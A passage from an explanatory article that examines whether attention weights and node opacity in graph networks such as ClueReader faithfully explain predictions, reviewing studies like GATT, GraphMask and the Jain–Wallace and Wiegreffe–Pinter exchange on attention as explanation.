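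Messages in a real head contain more than one number, which limits which other weights could give the same output. Brunner and colleagues proved that such alternatives generally exist once a head has at least two more inputs than its vectors have entries. BERT's heads use 64 entries, so a text of 66 tokens is long enough. The proof relies only on the output being a weighted sum, so it should also apply to a graph node with enough neighbours.

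To deal with this, Brunner and colleagues split the weights into a part that affects the output, which they call effective attention, and a part that the sum cancels out. Effective attention was identical to ordinary attention for texts of up to 64 tokens, but for longer texts the correlation between them fell as the text grew. The peak on the separator in BERT's middle layers disappeared from effective attention, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found by measuring vector lengths.

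The ordinary weights still aren't arbitrary, since they are the ones BERT computed, and someone might reasonably want to know what they are. But if two sets of weights have the same consequences, a viewer can't treat the difference between them as a difference in the reasons for the answer.

### Small gates on messages that matter

Attention weights may understate a message's importance as well as overstate it. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking*, tested a version of this on a model for semantic role labelling, the task of working out who did what to whom in a sentence. The model's graph consists of the grammatical links between words. The model has no attention weights, but it multiplies each message by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. Unlike attention weights, the gates on messages arriving at a node need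 not add up to 1. It is natural to interpret them the same way, however, and assume that the model ignores a message with a tiny gate.

The average gate was 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Schlichtkrull and colleagues dropped every message whose gate was more than one standard deviation below the average, or below about 0.09. This removed 42% of the edges and lowered the model's F1 score by 16.1 points, so the model had evidently relied a good deal on the messages with the smallest gates. They conclude that the gates scaled the messages and did not indicate how much each one contributed.

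Removing 42% of the messages at once might disrupt any network, whichever messages were removed. Schlichtkrull and colleagues warn that graph networks can become unstable when nodes lose many neighbours, and they do not report what happens when 42% of the edges are removed at random. But when their own method, GraphMask, replaced all but 4% of this model's messages with a learned constant, performance fell by only 0.62 points. Replacing messages is less disruptive than removing them, so the comparison isn't quite fair. It does show that most messages were dispensable and that the size of the gate was a poor way to identify them.

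### Why lines at different nodes are not comparable

The attention weights that arrive at a node add up to 1, so their typical size depends on how many neighbours the node has. An equal division gives each neighbour a weight of 0.5 if there are two and 0.02 if there are fifty. A weight of 0.10 is therefore a fifth of an equal share with two neighbours and five times an equal share with fifty, but the line drawn for it has the same thickness in both cases.

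So the thickest lines in a drawing will tend to be around nodes with few neighbours, even if the model has learned nothing about which neighbours matter. Dividing each weight by the equal share would correct for this, giving the two lines values of 0.2 and 5. ClueReader's drawings use the attention weights, and Gao and colleagues don't mention this correction.

How much the problem affects ClueReader depends on which account of the model one follows. The 2021 account includes a catch-all edge that gives every node the same number of neighbours, so the problem would not arise if each node's weights add up to 1 over all of them. The revised account has ten types of edge and no catch-all, so the number of neighbours varies. It is also unclear whether the weights add up to 1 over all neighbours. The softmax in *ClueReader* covers the whole neighbourhood, but the update formula uses a separate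 weight for each type of edge and does not specify how the model normalises them. If the model normalises them within each type, a mention node's only candidate would always have a weight of 1, and the line between them would be as thick as possible on every question.

### What averaging does to a path

Averaging an edge's many weights, the obvious way to get a single thickness, hides disagreement between heads. If one head gives 0.9 to neighbour A and 0.1 to neighbour B, and another head does the reverse, both averages are 0.5. The two edges are then drawn equally thick, just as they would be if each head had weighted the neighbours equally.

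Averaging over layers does more damage, because a path depends on the order of its steps. Take two edges of the memorial question: the first leads from the memorial to "Hampton Wick" in one document, and the second from there to "Hampton Wick" in the other. For information to travel along both in two layers, the first edge must carry it in layer 1 and the second in layer 2. Compare two models with these weights:

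| | Memorial to "Hampton Wick", layer 1 | Same edge, layer 2 | "Hampton Wick" to "Hampton Wick", layer 1 | Same edge, layer 2 | Share that travels the path | Average weight of each edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.5 |
| Model 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.5 |

The share that travels the path is 81 times as large in model 1 as in model 2, but a drawing of the averages would look the same for both.

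Some of the weights in an average may not affect the answer. ClueReader scores only mention and candidate nodes, so a message that reaches a subject, reasoning or support node in the fifth layer arrives too late to affect any score. Such weights alone could make the line between the memorial and "Hampton Wick" thick.

### Following the weights through the layers

*Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes a remedy for the loss of paths. Its method, GATT, works backwards from the target node, the one whose output needs explaining. That node's final vector depends on its neighbours' vectors one layer earlier, which depend on their neighbours' vectors a layer before that, and so on. These dependencies form a branching diagram called the computation tree, in which the same edge can appear several times. For each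 appearance of an edge, GATT multiplies the edge's attention weight by all the weights between it and the target node, then adds up the products for that edge.

In one of their examples, a network with two layers classifies node 27, and the edge in question runs from node 40 to node 27. In the second layer its weight is 0.25, and the message goes straight into the final vector. In the first layer its weight is 0.9, but the result must then pass through node 27's weight on itself in the second layer, which is also 0.25. The edge's score is therefore

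$$0.25 + 0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.475$$

A plain average would be (0.9 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.575. The difference is larger for more distant edges. Suppose an edge from node 70 to node 40 had a weight of 0.9 in both layers. Its average would be 0.9, so it would look like the more important edge. GATT would give it 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225, because its first-layer message reaches node 27 only through node 40, and its second-layer message never reaches node 27.

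For a network with $L$ layers, let $A(m)$ be the table of all attention weights in layer $m$, with $[A(m)]_{j,i}$ the weight that node $j$ gives to node $i$. The score of the edge from $i$ to $j$, for target node $v$, is

$$\phi_{i,j}^{v} = \sum_{m=1}^{L} \big[A(L)\,A(L-1)\cdots A(m+1)\big]_{v,j}\,[A(m)]_{j,i}$$

The matrix product sums over every route from $j$ to $v$ through the remaining layers. The last layer has no layers after it, so its product is the identity matrix.

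Shin and colleagues compared GATT with plain averages on seven real datasets. In four of them (Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed and Arxiv), the nodes are scientific papers and the edges are citations. In the other three (Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin), the nodes are university web pages and the edges are links. The networks classified nodes. For 100 randomly chosen nodes per dataset, the researchers weakened each relevant edge in turn by setting its raw score to zero before the softmax, and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell. A good method should give high scores to edges whose weakening causes a large fall. The table shows the correlation between each method's scores and these falls for networks with three layers and one attention head. GAT is the network of Veličković and colleagues, and GATv2 is a later variant that computes raw scores more flexibly.

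| Dataset | GAT, with GATT | GAT, with averages | GATv2, with GATT | GATv2, with averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Citeseer | 0.87 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Pubmed | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Arxiv | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| Cornell | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.09 | −0.05 |
| Texas | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Wisconsin | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

In GAT, the attention weights contained a lot of information about which edges mattered, but averaging destroyed most of it. When Shin and colleagues added up an edge's weights without multiplying along the path, the correlation on Pubmed fell from 0.85 to 0.42 in a three-layer model. In a two-layer model it fell only from 0.88 to 0.77, as one would expect if the order of steps matters more on longer paths, such as those through ClueReader's five layers.

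They also used an artificial task called Infection, where the right explanation is known in advance. Some nodes are infected, and the network must predict the distance from a given node to the nearest infected one. The relevant edges are those on the path between them, so this is the closest of their tests to following a chain of clues. They measured how often a method ranks a relevant edge above an irrelevant one; guessing scores 0.5. For GAT, GATT scored 0.998 and averaged attention weights scored 0.879. For GATv2, the scores were 0.863 and 0.472. The test assumes that the network used the path to find the distance, which is likely but not certain, given that GAT got 93% of nodes right and GATv2 nearly all of them.

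The weak correlations for GATv2 on the real datasets are a reason for caution. GATT was much better there at predicting whether weakening an edge would change the predicted class than at predicting the size of the effect. On Cora, it ranked an edge that changed the class above one that didn't 99.7% of the time. Shin and colleagues attribute the difference between GAT and GATv2 to GAT's simpler attention, in which all nodes rank their possible neighbours in the same order. ClueReader computes its raw scores with a small neural network, which may make it more like GATv2 in this respect.

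Even for GAT, the correlations may overstate how well the method works. They are sensitive to a few edges with large effects, and when Shin and colleagues compared only the rank order of edges on Arxiv, the correlation dropped from 0.77 to 0.18. Agreement also fell when the model had more heads, whose weights were averaged before applying GATT. With eight heads instead of one, the correlation for three layers fell from 0.85 to 0.60 on Pubmed and from 0.86 to 0.70 on Cora. GATT still did far better than plain averages.

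GATT corrects the order of the steps, but it uses only attention weights. In a single-layer network, an edge's GATT score is its weight, so GATT would rank A first and C last in the example with three neighbours. The formula also omits ClueReader's gates and its division by edge type, so someone would have to add them. Part of GATT's advantage comes from nearby edges appearing more often in the computation tree. This part would disappear in ClueReader, because its catch-all edge puts every node one step from every other. Shin and colleagues' study excludes graph transformers, which also usually connect all nodes.

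### What a labelled node contains

A path through the graph explains an answer in words only if the nodes still represent the words on their labels. Brunner and colleagues tested this in BERT, using 408 short texts averaging 58 tokens. In BERT, each token starts with its own vector, and twelve layers of attention mix the vectors.

They first tested whether a token can still be identified from its vector in later layers. They trained a linear function to map the vector from a given layer back to the token's starting vector, then checked which token in the text was the closest match. Even after the last layer, this picked out the right token 93% of the time, so by this test the token labels are mostly accurate.

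But a vector may contain enough of a word to identify it and still consist mostly of other things. To estimate the proportions, Brunner and colleagues measured how sensitive each vector was to small changes in each input token. If $e_j^l$ is the vector at position $j$ after layer $l$, and $x_i$ is the input token at position $i$, the contribution of $x_i$ is

$$c_{i,j}^{l} = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j^l / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j^l / \partial x_k \rVert}$$

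The contributions to each vector add up to 100%. A token's median contribution to its own vector was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, 30% of vectors depended more on another token than on their own.

A contribution of 10.7% is still about six times an equal share in a text of 58 tokens, so a token usually remains the largest single influence on its own vector. Most of the rest comes from nearby words, although distant words contribute more in later layers. The measure captures only sensitivity to small changes, and Brunner and colleagues don't claim to explain how a vector can be so mixed and yet so easy to identify. They object to the common practice of adding up the attention a position receives across layers, because the position holds a different mixture in each layer. A drawing that gives an edge one thickness for all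 five layers of ClueReader would have the same problem.

How much of this applies to ClueReader is uncertain. It has fewer layers than BERT, which should mean less mixing. But it starts from vectors that already combine each phrase with the surrounding text and the question, and its first gate adds more of the question to every node in every layer. The question contains the name of the Hampton Wick War Memorial, so the borough's vector can depend on that name even if nothing has travelled along the lines between them. Some of what the "Hampton Wick" node passes on may also have come from the question rather than from either document.

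## What a node's opacity measures

The darkness of a candidate or mention node in ClueReader's drawings shows its output score. The model computes this score at the end, much closer to the answer than an attention weight, so a dark node is easier to interpret than a thick line. Being so close to the answer also limits how much the node can explain.

### From scores to an answer

Call the network that scores candidate nodes $f_{can}$ and the one that scores mention nodes $f_{men}$. Let $n_c$ be the final vector of candidate $c$, and $M_c$ the set of its mentions in the documents. The candidate's final score is

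$$a_c = \gamma\, f_{can}(n_c) + (1-\gamma)\max_{m \in M_c} f_{men}(n_m)$$

The candidate with the highest $a_c$ is the answer. The number $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two parts, and Gao and colleagues chose it by trying four values.

ClueReader's results imply that the maximum is taken separately for each candidate, although its printed formula doesn't specify this. Tu and colleagues do specify it for HDE, which adds the two scores. When $\gamma$ is 0, only the mention scores count, so a single maximum over all mentions would give every candidate the same final score, and the model could only guess. With $\gamma$ at 0, ClueReader answered 59.7% of WikiHop's development questions correctly.

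Here are some invented scores for two candidates in the memorial question.

| Candidate | Score of its candidate node | Scores of its mention nodes | Final score, γ = 0.5 | Final score, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London Borough of Richmond upon Thames | 2.0 | 3.0 and 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Another borough | 2.4 | 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

With $\gamma$ at 0.5, Richmond upon Thames wins even though its blue node is paler than its rival's. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 makes the darkest blue node the answer in every case, so the rival wins. The rival's three mentions help it less than a viewer might expect, because only the score of 1.2 can enter the sum, and making the other two scores far lower would not change it.

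A dark candidate node therefore mostly shows which answer the model chose. It doesn't show whether the borough's score came from the path through Hampton Wick, from another path, or from what the text encoder put into the vector before any message passing, because each would produce the same kind of number. The model's answer always has the highest score, even when it is wrong.

A dark mention node may be more useful because it identifies one place in one document. But this helps only if the node's score counts towards the answer, and it may not.

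### Mention scores that may count for nothing

Gao and colleagues report these accuracies on the development sets:

| γ | Multiplier of the candidate score | Multiplier of the best mention score | WikiHop | MedHop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 59.7% | 42.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 66.1% | 44.2% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 66.5% | 48.2% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 59.1% | 43.3% |

The best setting on both datasets is $\gamma = 1$, where the printed formula multiplies every mention score by zero. If the drawings come from that model, the shades of green represent numbers that did not affect the final sum. If they come from a model with $\gamma = 0.5$, the best mention score had the same weight as the candidate score.

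The paper does not give the value of $\gamma$ used for its figures. The counts of right and wrong answers that Gao and colleagues report for the development sets give accuracies of 66.5% on WikiHop and 48.2% on MedHop. These match the accuracies for $\gamma = 1$, so the main model and the figures probably used that setting.

If the model also used the formula in training with $\gamma = 1$, the mention scorer would have no effect on the error. Training changes a network's parameters according to their effect on the error, so the scorer's parameters would stay at or near their random starting values. The green shading would then come from an untrained scorer applied to trained vectors, and the place that the web page about Queensville marks as having the highest mention score in the text would be more or less arbitrary.

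All of this follows from the printed formula, which the program may not match. *ClueReader* describes the mention nodes as taking part in both the learning and the final prediction, which is hard to reconcile with a multiplier of zero. The program might train the mention scores separately. It might also add them at full strength whatever the value of $\gamma$, so that $\gamma = 1$ would give the same plain sum as in HDE. But that would make the drop at $\gamma = 1.5$ harder to explain, because training could easily compensate for candidate scores that were 1.5 times as large. The code would show what the program does, but the two accounts refer readers to a project website for further sample pages, and the journal version lists its data as available on request.

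The accuracies also don't prove that mention scores are useless. The gap between $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$ is about 20 questions on WikiHop and 14 on MedHop, and a second training run might shrink or reverse it. In HDE, the two kinds of score were about equally useful. Accuracy fell by 1.0 percentage point when Tu and colleagues left out the candidate scores and by 1.5 points when they left out the mention scores. They consider the larger drop reasonable because a mention carries information from its surroundings in the document and a listed candidate does not.

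Mention nodes can affect the answer even when their scores don't. As Tu and colleagues point out, a node whose score is left out of the sum still exchanges messages with its neighbours. A mention of the borough can pass information to the borough's candidate node in every layer, and isolating the mention nodes lowers ClueReader's accuracy on both datasets. Opacity doesn't measure this contribution. The mention sends its last message in the fifth and final layer, based on its vector after the fourth. The scorer uses the mention's vector after the fifth, which can't affect the answer when $\gamma = 1$. Whether a mention is dark or nearly transparent, it might have supplied the information that made its candidate win, or nothing at all.

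### How scaling shapes the picture

An output score can be any number, but opacity has to lie between 0 (invisible) and 1 (solid), so the drawing program needs a rule for converting one into the other. Gao and colleagues don't give theirs. One common rule is min-max scaling:

$$\text{opacity}_i = \frac{s_i - s_{min}}{s_{max} - s_{min}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the node's score, and $s_{min}$ and $s_{max}$ are the lowest and highest scores among nodes of its type. The lowest-scoring node of each type is always invisible, and the highest-scoring is always solid.

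A useful comparison is the softmax, which also turns raw attention scores into weights. Applied to the candidates' final scores, it gives them shares that add up to 1. Tu and colleagues treat HDE's final scores as such a distribution when they train it, so the shares are a fair measure of how strongly a model of this kind prefers one candidate over another. The table assumes three candidates and $\gamma = 1$, so a candidate's node score is also its final score.

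| Scores | Opacity under min-max scaling | Softmax shares |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 10, 0 | 1.00, 0.50, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
| 0.02, 0.01, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.50, 0.00 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 10, 7, 0 | 1.00, 0.70, 0.00 | 0.95, 0.05, 0.00 |
| 4.0, 3.9, −2.0 | 1.00, 0.98, 0.00 | 0.52, 0.47, 0.00 |

The first two rows would produce identical drawings, even though the model gives two of the candidates almost no share in one row and gives all three nearly equal shares in the other. In the third row, a candidate with a share of only 5% has a fairly dark node. The last row has two almost solid nodes, which correctly shows that the candidates are close, but a viewer could take both for confident choices when each has only about half the total.

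One extreme score can also change other candidates' opacities. If the last row had a fourth candidate with a score of −96, the candidate with −2.0 would go from invisible to an opacity of 0.94, almost as dark as the winner, although its share would still be close to zero.

Using the shares themselves as opacities would avoid these problems, but the nodes could be almost invisible. With 20 candidates and no preference among them, each node would have an opacity of 0.05. The shares would also mean less for mention nodes, because ClueReader takes the maximum of their scores and doesn't apply a softmax across all of them. Printing the scores next to the nodes would be simpler.

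Whichever rule applies, opacity can only be used to compare nodes of the same type. A green node and a blue node with the same opacity can have very different scores. Even equal scores would not mean the same thing, because different networks produced them.

When the scale is known, opacity can show that the model had a close second choice or that it barely distinguished the candidates. For a wrong answer, it can show whether the right one scored almost as high or far lower. If the darkest mention and the darkest candidate node belong to different candidates, the two scorers' results conflict, and someone checking the model might want to look at that question first, provided that training shaped the mention scorer at all. These are all facts about the model's output, and they don't imply that any dark node caused the answer.

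### Weak contrast on MedHop

*ClueReader* makes this kind of inference from the weak contrast of the MedHop drawings. Gao and his co-authors believe that the nodes' vectors were alike and the candidates hard to separate because the model learned the drugs' features poorly.

This is believable because ClueReader gives random starting vectors to words outside its vocabulary, which probably include most of the drugs' accession numbers. The model could adjust the word vectors during training on MedHop, but MedHop has only 1,620 training questions, compared with 43,738 for WikiHop.

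However, the drawings alone are weak evidence for it, because there are only six graphs per dataset. If the scaling was min-max within each graph, every graph would contain both a solid and an invisible candidate node unless all the scores were equal. Scores within 0.02 of each other could look as varied as scores spread over a range of 20. Lower contrast could then only mean that the nodes in between were closer in opacity, which a single very low score could cause by making all the others dark. If $\gamma$ was 1 and the mention scorer was untrained, the contrast among green nodes would not indicate how well the model had learned the drugs.

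Even if the scores were closer together on MedHop, that wouldn't show that the candidates' vectors were. The scorer reduces a vector of several hundred numbers to one, so quite different vectors can receive similar scores. Measuring the distances between the vectors before and after message passing would test whether they had moved closer together.

If the vectors did turn out to be alike, poor learning of drug features would be only one possible cause. Message passing also tends to make vectors alike, and Gao and colleagues suspect that this smoothing lowered ClueReader's accuracy when they used more than five layers. On MedHop, accuracy was 42.4% with three layers, 43.3% with four, 48.2% with five and 45.0% with six. If smoothing were already the main problem at five layers, three or four should have done better, but they did worse. This counts somewhat against smoothing, but fewer layers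 also carry information less far, which could offset any gain from reduced smoothing.

The language toolkit may also have missed entities that connect one document to the next, which is the cause they give elsewhere for the low accuracy on MedHop. The candidates might then look alike because the model received little evidence that distinguished them. Restoring a missing entity, such as a protein, to the graph would take a better entity finder, but drug codes the model had rarely seen would still need better vectors.

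### From a selective response to a cause

The comparison with grandmother cells gives the shading some of its appeal. *ClueReader* traces the idea to a 1969 lecture by the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin and cites the well-known case of a patient with epilepsy who had a neuron that responded to the actress Jennifer Aniston, whether the patient saw a photograph of her, a cartoon or her written name. The drawings are supposed to show similar selectivity in the mention and candidate nodes.

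Such a recording shows what the neuron responds to, but not that the patient needs it to recognise Aniston, since many other cells may respond to her as well. Testing that would require silencing the neuron and seeing whether recognition suffers. Gao and his co-authors take the lower accuracy at $\gamma = 1.5$, where the candidate nodes get too much weight, as support for the importance of the larger network behind the cell. But the candidate's vector depends on the rest of the network at every value of $\gamma$. The printed formula suggests a more ordinary reason for the drop, which is that at 1.5 a candidate loses half a point for every point its best mention scores.

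Artificial networks make the silencing experiment easy, and Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, did it with three networks that classify images. The networks had been trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (a much larger set of photographs). For each unit, meaning a single artificial neuron or one of the feature maps in an image network, they computed a selectivity index:

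$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. A unit that responds equally to all classes has a selectivity of 0.

They then fixed each unit's activity at zero and recorded how much the network's error rose. They concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to which units are important, not that all units are equally important. On MNIST, the rank correlation between selectivity and the rise in error was only 0.095, and many highly selective units could be silenced with little effect. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, mainly because of a pattern in the early layers, so the selective units tended to matter less. On ImageNet, silencing selective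 units was no more harmful than silencing the others. Morcos and colleagues got similar results with a second measure, which also credits units that carry information about several classes.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) replied within months that overall accuracy is the wrong thing to measure, because a unit that responds to one class might matter only for that class. Removing a single selective unit could sharply lower accuracy on a particular class, and selectivity predicted such losses reasonably well. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, note that in this line of work the class that suffered was not always the one to which the unit responded, and that other classes sometimes improved enough to leave overall accuracy unchanged. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found that removing a tenth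 or a quarter of the filters in a layer could lower accuracy on some classes and raise it on others.

A unit's depth in the network may matter too, but the evidence is inconsistent. *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution* (2018) reports a strong relation between selectivity and importance in shallow layers that faded with depth, but no correlation on ImageNet. Morcos and colleagues had found a negative relation in early layers and none in later layers.

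Silencing one unit at a time, like masking one word at a time, understates a unit's importance if others carry the same information. This weakness affects both sides of the dispute. In an earlier study that Leavitt and Morcos describe, removing single units suggested that selectivity didn't help, but removing many together suggested that it did. A reader's graph could easily contain such duplication, since several documents may mention the same borough.

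Leavitt and Morcos avoided the problem by changing how much selectivity the networks learned. They added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised the average selectivity of the units. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, penalising selectivity raised the accuracy of one network by more than 2%. On CIFAR-10, they cut average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of around 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried. They also checked whether the penalty had merely shifted selectivity from single units to combinations of units, and found that it had mostly disappeared. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes from these results that the selectivity of single neurons may be "a red herring" for anyone trying to understand a network.

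That conclusion is about image classifiers, and results for language are mixed. In one study cited by Leavitt and Morcos, removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing other units. In another, removing a well-known "sentiment neuron" had no clear effect. Together, the experiments show that a selective response is a reason to test a unit's importance but cannot replace the test.

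Applying this to ClueReader's nodes takes some care because they differ from units. A unit is a fixed part of a network that responds to thousands of images, so researchers can measure which kinds it responds to most strongly. The candidate node for Richmond upon Thames exists only while the model answers a question that lists the borough, and the same scorer scores every candidate in every question. No part of ClueReader is reserved for that borough in the way the patient's neuron seemed to be reserved for Aniston.

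Candidate nodes are also at the output, and Leavitt and Morcos left the output layer out of their experiments because a classifier's output has to respond differently to different classes. ClueReader's training likewise pushes the right candidate's score above the rest, so any successfully trained version would produce one dark blue node among pale ones, whether it had followed the clues or taken a shortcut. With $\gamma$ at 1, the mention nodes are closer to the internal units Leavitt and Morcos studied, since they can affect the answer only through the messages they send. Testing whether a dark mention contributed to the answer would require altering its messages and measuring how the candidates' scores change.

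## Experiments on whether attention explains a prediction

In 2019, several groups of researchers altered attention weights, or the inputs behind them, and measured how the output changed. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should broadly agree with other measures of which inputs matter, and replacing them with very different weights should change the prediction. Neither expectation held consistently in their models. The dispute that followed was mostly about the test that replaced the weights.

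### Attention compared with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace mainly studied the BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text one word at a time and carries information from each word to the next. It reads in both directions, so the vector it produces for a word can reflect any other word in the text. One layer of attention combines these vectors into a weighted sum, and a final layer turns the sum into a prediction. ClueReader is more complicated, with five layers of attention and gates after each.

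They trained these models to classify texts, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and to answer questions. Some of the questions came from CNN news articles in which codes replace the names, and the model had to supply the missing name in a sentence about the article. The others came from bAbI, a collection of artificial stories with separate tasks for questions that need one, two or three statements to answer. Those that need two or three are the closest in the study to multi-hop questions, because the model has to chain the statements together.

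For each word, Jain and Wallace computed two measures of importance. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes under a tiny change to the word, with the attention weights fixed. Leave-one-out importance is the change in output after deleting the word. They compared each measure with the attention weights by Kendall's τ, a correlation between rankings that is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. These are the averages for question answering:

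| Questions | Average length in tokens | BiLSTM's accuracy | BiLSTM: attention and gradient | BiLSTM: attention and leave-one-out | Simpler encoder: attention and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 761 | 64% | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI, one statement | 8 | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| bAbI, two statements | 67 | 48% | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| bAbI, three statements | 421 | 62% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.76 |

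If there are no ties, a τ of 0.11 means that the two rankings put about 56% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. The highest BiLSTM figure, 0.31, corresponds to only about 66%. Attention did somewhat better in classification, where its correlation with the gradient was between 0.35 and 0.47 on every dataset except one of newsgroup posts. This study suggests that question answering is one of the worse tasks for using attention as an explanation.

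Long texts contain many words that hardly matter, whose order in any ranking is close to arbitrary, and this could lower the correlations. Jain and Wallace accept this but point out that it should affect all the measures. Leave-one-out importance still correlated more strongly with the gradient than with attention, by over 0.2 on average. They can't rule out that attention identifies the few most important words correctly and orders the rest badly. That would matter for drawings, since a viewer mostly notices the thickest lines.

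The last column of the table gives the results when Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately. Each vector then contains information about only one word, and the correlations were far higher. They suspect that the correlations are lower with the BiLSTM because the model computes attention over vectors that mix information from many words, while the heatmap displays the weights over the original words. However, the simpler encoder was markedly worse at answering questions. ClueReader's encoder is more like the BiLSTM in that its vectors also mix information from many words.

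### Different weights, same output

Jain and Wallace then changed the weights directly. In one example, a BiLSTM read a hostile film review and gave it a score of 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. The model put a large weight on "waste", which looks like a good reason for the low score. Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights among the words 100 times, and the median change in the score was 0.006.

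For each text, they also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 in question answering. For the film review, they found weights that emphasized "was" instead of "waste" and still produced a score of 0.01. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets that don't overlap. In many texts, they found weights close to that maximum. The search usually failed for hospital records of patients with diabetes, probably because a few words in those records determine the prediction.

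Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so a heatmap of either set of weights is misleading. They acknowledge that the trained attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the alternative weights and that some predictions may have several plausible explanations.

### The reply

Those two concessions became the main objections in *Attention is not not Explanation*, a reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019). They found the correlation results convincing but objected that Jain and Wallace had treated the weights as free parameters that can be set by hand. In a trained model, the attention layer computes the weights from the same vectors that they multiply, and training has adjusted all the parts to work together. Setting the weights by hand, separately for each text, doesn't show that any model would produce them.

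They also argued that attention can provide an explanation without being the only one. The model reduces a typical film review in the data, which has 179 words, to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many weightings give the same result.

Wiegreffe and Pinter make two observations about question answering, although they ran no experiments on it. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output more on the CNN questions than elsewhere, so the weights seem to have mattered more there. And in the examples that Jain and Wallace printed, the alternative weights emphasized another occurrence of the correct word. One bAbI story reads "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question asks where Sandra is. A model can get "garden" from either sentence, but only the second is about Sandra. A reader's graph may likewise contain several mentions of the same borough,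 and moving the thick line from one mention to another would give a different explanation of the same answer.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, which they ran on BiLSTMs that sort texts into two classes. They started by fixing all the weights to be equal and training the model again. On two sets of news texts, this lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01. They dropped both datasets from the later tests on the principle that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Equal weights cost more on the medical records, as the first two rows of this table show:

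| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word-by-word model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-by-word model, the BiLSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
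| Word-by-word model, adversarial weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested how much the weights vary by chance, by training eight models that differed only in their random starting values. The weights hardly varied for the film sentences but varied a great deal for records of patients without diabetes. Jain and Wallace's alternative weights for those records are therefore less impressive, since ordinary retraining also produces very different ones. A viewer of a reader's graph could reasonably ask for the same check, because a line whose thickness changes greatly from one training run to the next is a poor basis for an explanation.

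The test most favourable to attention uses the word-by-word model in the table. This model processes each word without its context, so Wiegreffe and Pinter used it to test whether the BiLSTM's weights contain useful information about the words themselves. On all four datasets, the model did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it had learned itself, so the BiLSTM's weights are not arbitrary. But this shows only that they emphasize words that are informative for the task. The BiLSTM might have relied on other words, or on the same information spread over many vectors, and its weights would still have helped the word-by-word model.

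For the last test, they trained a complete model to imitate the original's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. The training objective was

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\Vert\, \alpha_b)$$

where TVD is the distance between the predictions $\hat{y}$ of the adversarial model $a$ and the original model $b$, KL is a measure of the difference between their attention weights $\alpha$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards that difference. This approach meets their own objection, because the adversarial model computes its weights in the normal way for every text. It succeeded in part. On each dataset, Wiegreffe and Pinter obtained a model with an average divergence of over 0.4 from the original weights and almost the same F1 score. Larger differences tended to cost accuracy: at a divergence of 0.69, the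 F1 score for diabetes fell to 0.643. For the film sentences, they could increase the divergence to more than 0.6 at almost no cost. The adversarial weights were mostly poor guides for the word-by-word model, with anaemia as the exception.

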